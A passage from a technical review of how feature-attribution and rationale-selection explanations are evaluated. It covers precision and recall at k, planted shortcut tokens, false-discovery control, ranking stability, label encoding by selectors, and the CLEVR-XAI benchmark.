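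Ties make this much worse. Explanation A gives every word the same score, so its curve has only one real point, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.08. Average precision correctly gives it 0.08. But some software starts the curve at a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, and the area under a straight line from there to explanation A's only point is 0.54. Subtracting the chance level and rescaling would still leave 0.50 for an explanation that contains no information. *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* examined ten tools and estimated that more than 3,000 studies have used them. The tools connect the points differently, so they can report different areas for the same data. The paper warns that linear interpolation across ties can overestimate the area.

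LIME produces ties in images because it gives the same score to every pixel in a superpixel (a patch of similar pixels). Suppose the highest-scoring superpixel contains 400 pixels, including all 200 pixels in the known set. At *k* = 200, only half of the tied pixels are selected, and precision could be anything from 0 to 1 depending on which ones the software lists first. Breaking the ties at random gives a precision of 0.5 on average. It is better to treat each superpixel as one feature, or to allow only cutoffs that keep superpixels whole.

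### Finding planted words in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted one or two words in each text and set *k* to the number of planted words. They used three data sets: single sentences from film reviews (SST2), full film reviews about ten times as long (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They planted three kinds of shortcut, using new tokens that the original texts didn't contain:

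- Single token: one token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- Token in context: the same tokens determine the label, but only if a third special token is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: two tokens both appear, and whichever comes first determines the label.

In a summary of the work, Filippova and Ebert (2022) give the example "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie", which is labeled negative because "zeroa" comes before "onea". Without "onea", the sentence would keep its original positive label.

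For each shortcut, Bastings and colleagues made new examples by inserting the tokens at random positions in existing texts and changing the labels to match. This made each data set 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also put single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that neither token alone would reliably predict the label.

They then ran two tests to check that the tokens were the important features. First, models trained with the shortcut had to reach almost 100% accuracy on a test set in which every text contained it, and all of them scored at least 99.7%. Second, models trained on the original data had to do no better than chance on the same texts. They scored 50%, which shows that the rest of the text doesn't indicate the new label. The models trained with the shortcut could still classify normal texts, as their accuracy on the original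 test sets fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

These tests are convincing for single tokens but less so for the token in context. Every text in the test set contains the third token, so a model that ignored it and always followed the other one would pass both tests. The ordinary training texts with single special tokens make such a model less likely, but neither test rules it out. For that model, an explanation with a precision of 0.5 would be correct.

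The main metric was precision at *k*, averaged over all the texts, with *k* = 1 for the single token and *k* = 2 for the others. Because *k* = *c*, this precision equals recall. The second metric was mean rank, the average depth in the ranking needed to find all the planted tokens. Its best possible value is 1 for the single token and 2 for the others. Its printed formula subtracts the sets in the wrong order and would always give 1, but the written description and the results fit the intended meaning.

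Bastings and colleagues tested both BERT, an attention-based network pretrained on large amounts of text, and an LSTM, an older design that processes words in sequence. Both models represent each word by hundreds of numbers, so a word's gradient also contains hundreds of numbers, which the method has to reduce to one score. The L2 norm squares the numbers, adds them up and takes the square root. The mean averages them, so positive and negative numbers can cancel. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient number by its input number and adds up the results.

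The table shows precision at *k*, averaged over the three data sets. The integrated gradients results use one of the stronger settings for each model. The LIME results use 3,000 altered copies of the text, in which an "unknown word" token replaces each deleted word.

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
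| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Every method did far better than chance in the LSTM tests, where a random ranking averaged 0.03 for single tokens and 0.06 for pairs. But no method was best for both models. The L2 gradient found nearly every planted token in BERT and only about half of the paired tokens in the LSTM, while gradient × input did much better on the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry signals past some of its layers, make its gradients less noisy. Each result comes from a single training run, so the experiment doesn't show how much the ranking would change if the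 same model were retrained.

Small settings mattered as much as the choice of method. For BERT, replacing the mean with the L2 norm raised the gradient's single-token precision from 0.41 to 0.99. On the short film reviews, integrated gradients found 29% of single tokens with a baseline of zeros and 71% with a baseline of BERT's mask token. Using 1,000 steps between the baseline and the input instead of 100 made little difference. On the toxicity data, increasing the number of altered copies LIME used from 100 to 1,000 raised its single-token precision for BERT from 0.67 to 0.98.

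Methods with good precision at *k* sometimes had a poor mean rank. With the token in context on the long film reviews, LIME had a precision of 0.77 for BERT, but its mean rank was 97. It usually put at least one planted token at the top, but when it missed the other, a developer would often have had to read far down the list to find it. On the same task for the LSTM, integrated gradients had a precision of 0.67 and a mean rank of 118, while the L2 gradient had a precision of 0.50 and a mean rank of 22. Integrated gradients is the better choice here for someone who looks at only two words, but the L2 gradient is probably better for someone prepared to look at 25.

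These method rankings come from models that are now old. Filippova and Ebert recommended the L2 gradient for BERT classifiers that take a single text, and noted that a method that works well for one model may not work for another. For a newer model, repeating the test would be safer than relying on their recommendation.

### Choosing k by limiting false discoveries

Users can't compute precision without a known set of important features, but they can select features with a statistical test designed to keep precision high. The user chooses an acceptable false discovery rate, which is the expected fraction of selected features that are unimportant, and the test determines *k*. A rate of 0.2 corresponds to an expected precision of 0.8, if an empty selection counts as having a precision of 1. Statisticians call the expected recall of such a test its power.

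Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, proposed two tests of this kind. The Interpretability Randomization Test works as follows:

1. Replace one feature with a random but plausible value, given the other features, and record the model's output.
2. Repeat this *K* times and count how often the output is at least as high as the original one.
3. Add 1 to the count and divide by *K* + 1 to get a p-value, which is small if the original feature raised the output unusually far.
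4. Do the same for every feature, then apply a standard correction for multiple tests to decide how small a p-value has to be.

This takes thousands of model runs for a long text. The One-Shot Feature Test replaces each feature only once and records how far the output falls. If a feature doesn't matter, the output is as likely to rise as to fall. The number of large rises therefore gives an estimate of how many of the large falls are due to chance. The test selects all features whose fall is at least *z*, where *z* is the smallest value that satisfies

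(1 + number of rises of at least *z*) / (number of falls of at least *z*) ≤ target rate

If there are ten large falls and one large rise, the ratio is 2/10, which just meets a target of 0.2. Because the numerator adds 1 to the number of large rises, the test needs at least five large falls to meet that target, even when there are no large rises. For a single text with a two-word shortcut, the test must therefore select either nothing or at least three wrong words.

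Burns and colleagues pooled 95,518 words from 1,000 film reviews and tested them at a target error rate of 0.15. The test selected about 4% of the words, or roughly four per review. The target applies to all the selected words together, so a particular review could have a much higher error rate. The theoretical guarantee is also very weak, because it multiplies the target by the largest number of features in any input. For these reviews, that gives a bound of more than 14, although an error rate can't exceed 1.

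The evidence that the tests work therefore comes mainly from simulations with a known set. At a target of 0.2, the results were:

| Data and model | Randomization: error rate | Randomization: recall | One-Shot: error rate | One-Shot: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features, neural network | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| Correlated features, neural network | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
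| Independent features, model with sharp thresholds | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| Correlated features, model with sharp thresholds | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

These are the one-sided versions, which detect only features that raise the output. The error rate exceeded the target only once, and only slightly. But in the last row, the first test met its target without finding any of the important features. *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (2025) notes that any procedure that selects nothing has a false discovery rate of zero but misses every important feature. A low error rate, like high precision, therefore needs to be reported with a measure of recall.

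In these simulations, Burns and colleagues count a feature as important only if its value came from an unusual distribution instead of the one that supplies the replacements. The neural network uses all 25 features, since it adds up their absolute values. But the tests are meant to detect features whose values had a surprising effect on the prediction being explained, so they would correctly leave out a feature that the model always uses but whose value is ordinary.

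The replacements have to be realistic. In one photograph, an image generator filled in a patch of sky so badly that the model's confidence in the label "airship" fell from 0.97 to 0.81, and the test wrongly selected the sky. Replacing the airship lowered the confidence to 0.05. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe the same problem in brain scans. Blacking out irrelevant areas biased a network towards the answer "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible, and the bias tended to grow with the fraction of the image removed. This problem also affects the simpler rule of setting *k* to the number of top-ranked features deleted before the prediction changes. The prediction may change because the image has become unrealistic, which would make *k* too small. Sridhar and colleagues correct the model's outputs with a simple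 linear adjustment and recommend a separate one for each fraction removed.

Later work has applied false discovery control to related questions. *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* uses neural networks to find features relevant to an outcome. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) tests patterns inside a language model and selects 129 of them at a target false discovery rate of 10%. This target limits the average proportion of false selections over many repetitions, so more than 10% of the 129 could be false, although the paper suggests that researchers can report 10% as the maximum.

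Both papers test whether features are related to the correct answer, not whether a model relies on them. Burns and colleagues explain that the same test wouldn't work with the model's output in place of the correct answer. A neural network's output is an exact function of all its inputs, so almost any change to an input changes the output a little, and the test would find every feature important.

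### Is the top k stable?

Many attribution methods use random sampling, so a second run may select different features. In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) developed tests for whether the top of a ranking would stay the same with unlimited sampling. One of their procedures tests ranks from the top down and stops at the first one it can't confirm. The number of confirmed ranks can serve as *k*.

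The number of ranks that can be confirmed is often small. For more than 25% of the inputs in a credit data set with 20 features, Goldwasser and Hooker couldn't confirm even the first rank at the 5% significance level. Allowing a 20% chance of error raised the median number of confirmed ranks from one to two, and the highest number was six.

More sampling helps, but the amount required depends on the gap between the scores on either side of the cutoff. To separate two features at the 5% level, their formula gives a sample size of

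*n* = (1.96 / gap)² × (sum of the two variances)

If both variances are 1, a gap of 0.10 requires about 770 samples per feature, and a gap of 0.05 about 3,070. Choosing a *k* that falls at a large gap therefore takes far fewer samples than using a fixed *k*. *SHAP@k* (2023) reduces the number of samples by allowing some inaccuracy, and looks for a top *k* that is probably approximately correct. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023) compared the top five and top ten words from repeated runs and found that the rankings could differ even when the average error in the scores was low.

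Stability can't determine *k* by itself, because selecting all the features gives the same result every time. Conti and colleagues' stability measure also favours larger selections. They run a method many times, count how often it selects the same set, and compare the odds of that set with its odds under a prior that gives each feature a 50% chance of being relevant. If 90% of runs select the same three features, the score is log(9 × 7), or 4.1. If 90% select the same ten features, it is log(9 × 1,023), or 9.1, because the prior gives a particular set of ten a lower probability. A stable selection can also be wrong. A gradient that misses a feature because the output has levelled off will miss it on every run.

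### What the reader needs

The best *k* depends on how costly each kind of mistake is to the person reading the explanation. If a missed feature costs *m* and a false alarm costs *f*, the total cost at a given cutoff is

*m* × (*c* − *h*) + *f* × (*k* − *h*)

For the beer review's ranking, *k* = 3 and *k* = 5 are the best choices if a miss is as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, the best choice is *k* = 21. Increasing *k* to 40 would find the last article but add 18 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 18 times as bad as a false alarm. F1 is highest at *k* = 8 in every case, because its formula doesn't include this ratio.

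A developer looking for a watermark in X-rays can't calculate this directly, because *c* and *h* are unknown. But the developer could plant similar marks in other images, train a similar network on them and measure how quickly hits become rarer down the ranking. It makes sense to keep adding features while the chance that the next one is important exceeds *f*/(*f* + *m*). If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the developer would stop once that chance fell below 1 in 11.

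A reader's limited attention may require a smaller *k*, and experiments can find the limit, even when the reader is a language model. *ADAG* (2026) gives a language model texts with the highest-scoring parts highlighted and asks it to describe what they have in common. The paper tested two ways of setting the highlight threshold, each with *k* = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and scored the resulting descriptions. The best setting used the highest threshold that still highlighted at least one piece of text.

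## What changes when a model selects its own rationale?

With LIME or a gradient, someone chooses how many features to keep after the attributions are computed. With a rationale selector, training determines this number, so precision and recall depend on the training objective. They also depend on the classifier, which learns to use whatever features the selector passes on.

### The selector's loss

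In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, the selector outputs a mask with one entry per word, 1 if the word goes on to the classifier and 0 if it doesn't. Training adjusts both networks to minimise

cost = (prediction − label)² + λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × (number of switches)

A switch is a place where the mask changes from 0 to 1 or back, so the last term penalises scattered words more than phrases. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁. The penalty is then 6λ₁ + 2λ₂, or 10λ₁, for six neighbouring words in the middle of a review, and 6λ₁ + 12λ₂, or 30λ₁, for six isolated words.

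If both penalties are zero, the model can select the whole review without penalty, as in explanation A from the beer review. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) point out in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* that the system can then default to an ordinary text classifier.

A strong penalty leads to explanation B instead. Selecting one article gives the same prediction error as selecting all eight, but the penalty is 5λ₁ instead of 40λ₁ if the articles are scattered. Successful training therefore produces a selector that highlights a single article, with a recall of 0.125.

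Whether this counts as a fault depends on which part of the model the explanation is supposed to describe. Explanation B describes the classifier accurately, because the classifier can't have used words it never received. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) calls this guarantee "certification of exclusion". But it doesn't cover the selector, which reads the whole review, so an unselected word can still change the prediction by changing which words the selector chooses.

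### Training with a yes-or-no mask

A tiny change to the selector's weights usually leaves every 0 and 1 in the mask unchanged, so there is no gradient to follow. Averaging the loss over all possible masks would give a gradient, but a 100-word review has about 10³⁰ masks, too many to evaluate.

Lei and colleagues train the selector with reinforcement learning. The selector gives each word a probability of being selected, and the training procedure samples a few masks and computes the loss for each. It then estimates the gradient by multiplying each mask's loss by the gradient of that mask's log-probability. On average, the resulting updates make high-loss masks less likely. The estimate is noisy because each mask gets a single loss value, with no breakdown by word.

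Bastings, Aziz and Titov use a continuous relaxation, in which mask entries can also lie between 0 and 1. For each word, the selector draws a number between 0 and 1 from a distribution whose shape it controls. The method stretches this range slightly, for example to −0.1 to 1.1, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. With the paper's example settings, an entry has a 16% chance of being exactly 0, a 21% chance of being exactly 1 and a 63% chance of being in between. The values in between change smoothly with the selector's weights, so ordinary gradient training works. The evaluation counts every word with an entry above 0 as selected, even if the classifier receives it at a small fraction of its strength.

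Both papers tested their selectors on beer reviews that rate several aspects of each beer. Annotators had marked the sentences that discuss each aspect in 994 reviews, and the papers measured the fraction of selected words that fell in sentences marked for the relevant aspect. The attention baseline keeps the words with the highest attention weights.

| Aspect | Words selected | Attention | Reinforcement learning | Continuous relaxation |
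|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look | 13–14% | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Smell | 7% | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Palate | 7% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The comparison is fair because the methods selected nearly the same amount of text. But every token in a marked sentence counts as correct, so a selector that picked only the full stops of marked sentences would have a precision of 1.

### Setting a target selection rate

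Lei and colleagues controlled how much text the model selected by trying values of the penalty λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004. This is awkward because the selection rate for a given penalty is known only after training.

Bastings, Aziz and Titov instead set a target rate for the share of words selected and adjust the penalty during training to reach it. Their loss includes λ × (expected rate − target), and λ rises while the selector picks too many words and falls while it picks too few. This produced the requested percentages on the beer reviews when they used the continuous relaxation. With reinforcement learning, training became unstable and sometimes ended with every word selected.

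Zhou and colleagues keep λ fixed and penalise the distance from the target in either direction:

penalty = λ × | (selected words in the batch) / (all words in the batch) − target rate |

They found training much more stable with this penalty than with the original one, especially for reinforcement learning. They also dropped the penalty on switches, because their planted articles aren't next to each other.

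With a target rate of 8%, explanation B no longer has the lowest loss in the hundred-word review, because selecting one word is now penalised too. But the penalty doesn't depend on which words are added, so once the selection includes one article, adding seven adjectives gives the same loss as adding the other seven articles.

Random sampling during training gives the selector some incentive to add articles. If it selects each of the eight articles with probability one half, it misses all of them only once in 256 attempts on average. If it gives only one article that probability and uses the rest of its budget on adjectives, it misses every article half the time. This incentive disappears once the selector picks a single article with near certainty, so the loss doesn't guarantee high recall.

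### When only the articles predict the label

Zhou and colleagues tested both kinds of selector on their beer reviews with planted articles, which make up 7.9% of the words. They trained models with target rates of 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15% on 10,000 reviews, and all the models reached over 97% accuracy on the test reviews.

Since the rates and the frequency of articles are known, one can calculate the highest scores a selector could get when the words of all the reviews are pooled:

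| Selection rate | Highest precision | Highest recall | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 9% | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 11% | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 13% | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 15% | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Articles make up 7.9% of the words. If the selector picks 7% of the words, it has to leave out some articles, so recall can't exceed 7/7.9. If it picks 15%, almost half of the selected words must be something else, so precision can't exceed 7.9/15.

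Every model came close to the best possible precision and recall except the continuous-relaxation model with the 7% target, which tended to select the first few words of every review. Suppose it selects the first seven words of the hundred-word review and one of them is an article. Its precision is 1/7, or 0.14, and its recall is 1/8, but the classifier can still predict the label from the selected words. This model also had over 97% accuracy, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem.

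The other models did so well partly because the penalty applies to a whole batch. Suppose one 100-word review contains four articles, another contains 12, and the target rate is 8%. If the target applies to the two reviews together, the selector can pick all 16 articles and nothing else, which gives perfect precision and recall. If it applies to each review separately, the selector must pick eight words from each, so it picks at least four wrong words in the first and misses at least four articles in the second. Pooled precision and recall are then at most 0.75. Zhou and colleagues plotted both limits and found that the successful models were close to the higher one.

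When the selection rate applies to the whole data set, a selector can also exceed the precision ceilings if precision is averaged over reviews instead of pooled. For example, given 100 reviews of 100 words, each with eight articles, a selector could pick only the articles in 92 reviews and every word in the other eight, for an overall selection rate of about 15%. Its pooled precision would be 0.52, but its average precision would be 0.93. The eight useless explanations would hardly affect the average, so an evaluation with a shared rate should also report how much the rate varies between reviews.

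### When half of the articles are uninformative

In their next experiment, Zhou and colleagues split each review at its midpoint. In one data set, the articles in the first half match the label as before. For the second half, they pick "a" or "the" at random and change every article there to that word. In another data set, the two halves swap roles.

Zhou and colleagues trained selectors with target rates of 3, 5, 7 and 9%, again with over 97% accuracy. The selectors picked almost only articles, but they included uninformative ones and missed informative ones. This made precision markedly lower than it could have been, especially with reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues suspect the noisy gradient estimates caused this.

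Accuracy can't reveal these mistakes. Suppose a selector picks "the", "the", "a" and "a", and only the first two are informative. The classifier can get the label right from the first word alone, even though the precision is 0.50. If a selection contained no informative article and the choice of words didn't give the label away, the classifier would guess right only half the time. An accuracy above 97% therefore implies that fewer than 6% of selections lacked an informative article, but it doesn't limit how many uninformative articles the selector added.

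The target rate affects how clearly precision reveals the problem. When the first half is informative, informative articles make up 4.1% of all words and uninformative ones 3.8%. The table compares the best possible selector with one that picks articles without distinguishing between the halves.

| Selection rate | Highest precision | Precision if both halves are treated alike |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.00 | 0.52 |
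| 5% | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 7% | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |

At a 9% rate, a selector that can't tell the informative half of the articles from the uninformative half picks every article and gets the highest possible score. Only the low rates test whether the selector can make this distinction. Measuring recall, however, calls for higher rates, because recall can't exceed 0.73 at a 3% rate.

Zhou and colleagues argue that highlighting an uninformative article misleads people more than highlighting some other word, because it suggests that the article influenced the prediction. Precision counts both mistakes equally. When a data set contains decoys like these, the fraction of selected words that are decoys is also worth reporting.

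### Fixed and variable numbers of features

Selectors for images and tables also require a choice of how many features to pass on. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, which fixes this number, *k*, in advance for all inputs. Its selector learns to pick the *k* features from which a second network can best reproduce the output of the model being explained. Chen and colleagues consider *k* "best left in the hands of the user".

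On artificial data, they set *k* to the number of features that determined the label and measured the median rank of those features. The median can hide a missed feature. If four important features have ranks 1, 2, 3 and 10, their median rank is 2.5, the same as for a perfect ranking, but recall at *k* = 4 would be 0.75.

INVASE (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) can select a different number of features for each input. Its loss includes a penalty for every selected feature, as in the original rationale model. Evaluations of INVASE usually report the true positive rate, which is recall, and the false discovery rate, which is 1 − precision.

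A variable *k* helps when the size of the known set varies. In one standard artificial data set, each input has 11 features. The label depends on features 1 and 2 if the eleventh is negative, and on features 3 to 6 otherwise. Counting the eleventh feature, the known set contains three features for half of the inputs and five for the other half. With *k* fixed at 4, average precision can't exceed 0.875 and average recall can't exceed 0.90.

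Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, compared L2X and INVASE on this data set and on a similar one where the known set always has five features. They also tested their own method, REAL-X, which selects a variable number of features.

| Known set | Method | Precision | Recall | How often feature 11 is selected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 5 features | L2X (*k* = 4) | 0.78 | 0.79 | 24% | 67.1% |
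| 3 or 5 features | INVASE | 0.99 | 0.81 | 41% | 71.3% |
| 3 or 5 features | REAL-X | 0.89 | 0.98 | 100% | 70.1% |
| 5 features | L2X (*k* = 5) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 62% | 76.7% |
| 5 features | INVASE | 0.99 | 0.86 | 38% | 80.6% |
| 5 features | REAL-X | 0.97 | 0.94 | 100% | 79.6% |

INVASE was far more precise than L2X and had somewhat higher recall, but these numbers depend heavily on the settings. *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* (2023) repeats the INVASE paper's results, including a recall of 0.998 and a precision of 0.897 on the first data set. Jethani and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the highest accuracy, which may explain some of the difference.

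Most of INVASE's missing recall in their comparison comes from feature 11, which INVASE left out for 62.4% of the inputs in the second data set. Since feature 11 is one of five known features, this lowers recall by 0.624/5, or 0.125, out of a total shortfall of 0.137. INVASE still had the highest accuracy of the three, even though the model needs the sign of feature 11 to apply the right formula.

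### Encoding the label in the selection

The classifier can determine from the mask which formula applies, even without feature 11. The first applies if it receives features 3 to 6, and the second if it receives features 7 to 10. The selector uses feature 11 but leaves it out of the selection, which avoids the penalty for one more feature. Jethani and colleagues proved that leaving out such features minimises the loss when the selector and classifier are trained together.

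A selector can pass on the label itself in the same way. Jethani and colleagues trained L2X to classify images of handwritten digits from a single pixel, and it reached 96.0% accuracy. One pixel's brightness isn't enough for the classifier to identify a digit, but the selector receives the whole image. It can identify the digit and select one particular pixel for every 3 and another for every 8, so the classifier only has to learn which pixel goes with which digit.

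They also proved that this solution is optimal: if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the optimal selection contains at most one feature. The beer review would allow an even simpler code, in which the selector picks the first word of positive reviews and the last word of negative ones. Accuracy would be perfect, but precision would be close to 0 unless those words were articles. Zhou and colleagues mention this concern but did not find such codes in their experiments.

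When no known set is available, one can check for encoding with a classifier that trained without the selector. Jethani and colleagues train one, called EVAL-X, on inputs from which they remove each feature with a probability of one half. The pattern of missing features then contains no information about the label. On the digits, it gave these results:

| Selector | Accuracy with its own classifier | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
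|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to guessing. On chest X-rays with or without an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, and guessing would give about 50%.

A low score with EVAL-X could also reflect a weakness of EVAL-X. It is trained on about 392 of an image's 784 pixels at a time, and almost never on just a few. Jethani and colleagues compared it with separate classifiers trained for each set of features and found similar results, but a large image has far too many possible selections to repeat this for every one.

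REAL-X trains its classifier the way EVAL-X is trained, on random selections of features, either before or alongside the selector. The classifier therefore can't adapt to a code in the selector's choices. REAL-X selected feature 11 for every input, but its precision was lower than INVASE's. Jethani and colleagues attribute the lower precision to the difficulty of predicting well from random selections.

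Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, keep the joint training but hide the mask from the classifier. Earlier systems usually replace unselected features with zeros, which are easy to recognise. Hide&Seek replaces them with values drawn at random from the same feature's distribution:

classifier's input = *m* × (real value) + (1 − *m*) × (random value)

Here *m* is the mask entry, which can take any value between 0 and 1. The penalty on the mask starts near zero and grows with the square of the training time, so halfway through training it is a quarter of its final size. Without this gradual increase, the selector can get stuck with a short selection that predicts badly.

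Random values don't completely rule out encoding. If two features are normally almost equal, a random replacement for one will stand out, and the classifier could learn to recognise it. Ellinson and colleagues show that drawing replacements that fit the selected features would prevent this, but such values are hard to generate. They found no encoding in their tests, even with highly correlated features. Hide&Seek's mask entries are continuous, so computing precision and recall again requires choosing a cutoff.

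Liu and colleagues describe encoding in ordinary text. In one positive beer review, which they say they picked for effect, the selector highlighted only a full stop. If the selector highlights full stops in positive reviews and avoids them in negative ones, the classifier can use a highlighted full stop to predict that a review is positive.

Liu and colleagues also trained a selector only to pick about 10% of each text, without seeing the labels. A classifier trained on these selections reached about 95% accuracy, while one trained on full texts reached only about 58% on them. Liu and colleagues conclude that the first classifier had learned from meaningless patterns. But it did much worse on reviews it hadn't seen, so it had probably memorised the training reviews. The experiment shows that a classifier can fit almost anything it is given, but it is weak evidence that selectors create a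 code in practice. Their remedy adds a third network that looks for selections that push the classifier towards the wrong label, and trains the classifier to treat those selections as uninformative.

### Comparing selectors with human annotations

Most studies of rationale selectors plant no features and instead compare the selections with words that people marked, which measures plausibility. The ERASER benchmark (DeYoung et al., 2020) standardised these comparisons for several text data sets.

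ERASER scores selections by F1 over individual words and by F1 over spans, where a predicted span counts as correct if its IoU with an annotated span is more than 0.5. If annotators marked words 11 to 20 and the selector picked words 14 to 21, the IoU would be 7/11, or 0.64, so the span would count. If the selector picked words 16 to 25, the IoU would be 5/15, or 0.33, so the span would not count even though five of its words are correct. Span scores suit phrases but not planted articles, because a three-word span around a single article has an IoU of only 0.33.

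For explanations that score every word, ERASER uses the area under the precision-recall curve. It also tests faithfulness by deleting the rationale or keeping only the rationale. These tests require a definite set of words, so ERASER takes the *k* highest-scoring words, where *k* is the average length of the human rationales in that data set. This treats all methods equally, but if a model relies on two words and people typically mark 20, most of the tested words will be irrelevant to the model.

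*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) sets *k* for each text to the number of words the annotators marked in it, much as Arras and colleagues do with pixels. It also reports the area under the curve and average F1 scores over 19 cutoffs, so its results don't depend only on a *k* taken from the annotations.

Models that select their own rationales need a different approach, because their selection rate has to be right before training ends. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) adjusts the target rate so that each method selects about 15% of the text, because human rationales in its data sets cover roughly 10 to 20%. The penalty for missing the target can't enforce it exactly, so the paper reports each method's actual selection rate next to its precision, recall and F1. Liu and colleagues use a similar penalty, as does *Boosting Explainability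 through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025). Both also penalise switches between selected and unselected words. Liu and colleagues apply the target to each text instead of the whole batch.

Reporting the share of words a selector actually picks lets readers calculate the highest scores it could get. If a selector picks 15% of the words in a data set where people marked 10%, its precision can't exceed 0.67 and its F1 can't exceed 0.80. If people marked 20% in a second data set, its recall can't exceed 0.75 and its F1 can't exceed 0.86. An F1 of 0.78 would therefore be close to the maximum on the first data set but further below it on the second.

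Small differences in the selection rate matter much less when the rates are close to the annotated share. If people marked 15% of the words, the highest possible F1 is 0.93 for a model that selects 13% and 0.94 for one that selects 17%. A soft constraint on the rate is good enough for comparing methods in that range. But F1 at a matched rate measures only how well a selector picks words once it has been given a rough number to pick.

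Language models have also begun to supply the annotations. *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025) used a language model to mark the important words in about a million examples. The model's marks had an IoU of 69% with manual ones, which the paper considers substantial agreement because ERASER's threshold is 50%. The model received each text with its correct label and marked words that justify that label. A selector that matches these marks has therefore found a plausible justification for the correct answer, even when its own classifier predicted a different one.

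## Do the metrics agree on which attribution methods work?

Within one benchmark, mass share, precision and recall often rank attribution methods similarly, especially when the set of known important features is small. They agree less when that set is large or when a few features receive most of the attribution. All three can disagree with tests that delete features. Changing one setting of a method sometimes matters more than switching to another method.

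### Questions about rendered scenes

Arras and colleagues published their benchmark in a journal in 2022 as CLEVR-XAI. It contains 10,000 rendered images and two sets of questions about them. The 39,761 simple questions each ask for the shape, colour, size or material of one object, and the network answered 98.2% of them correctly. The 100,000 complex questions can also involve comparing or counting objects.

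For a simple question, the known set contains only the object the question is about, so an explanation that highlights every object should score badly. A second, larger known set contains all the objects, so it tests only whether a method avoids the background, which is the same plain grey in every picture.

Arras and colleagues tuned every method separately for each metric, keeping the settings that scored highest on the target object, and reported scores on the same questions they used for tuning. The results therefore show the best each method can do, which is more than a user without a known set can expect. With a black baseline, integrated gradients scored 0.27 on both mass share and rank accuracy (precision with *k* set to the size of the known set). With the average colour of the training images as the baseline, it scored 0.71 on mass share and 0.53 on rank accuracy. SmoothGrad's mass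 share would have been at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors recommended, making it little better than a plain gradient.

| Method | Target object: mass share | Target object: rank accuracy | All objects: mass share | All objects: rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
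| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

The two metrics rank the methods in almost the same order on the target object. The metrics' rank correlation across all eleven methods in the published results is 0.94, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Even here, the metrics can disagree about a pair of methods. When the target object covered more than 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM and the plain gradient had the same rank accuracy, 0.55, but Grad-CAM's mass share was 0.29 and the gradient's was 0.82. Grad-CAM's coarse heat map probably peaked near the right object but spread much of its mass over the surrounding pixels. The gradient probably put most of its mass on a few pixels inside the object and ranked the remaining pixels poorly.

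Wojciech Samek, one of the paper's authors, also helped develop LRP. In *benchmarking neural network explanations*, an article from his research institute, BIFOLD, he said the team was "extremely happy" with LRP's result. The result doesn't seem to depend on elaborate tuning, since a simple version that uses one rule in every layer had a mass share of 0.80, still well above integrated gradients. But another standard LRP rule performed very poorly when applied throughout the network, so the result doesn't support every version of LRP.

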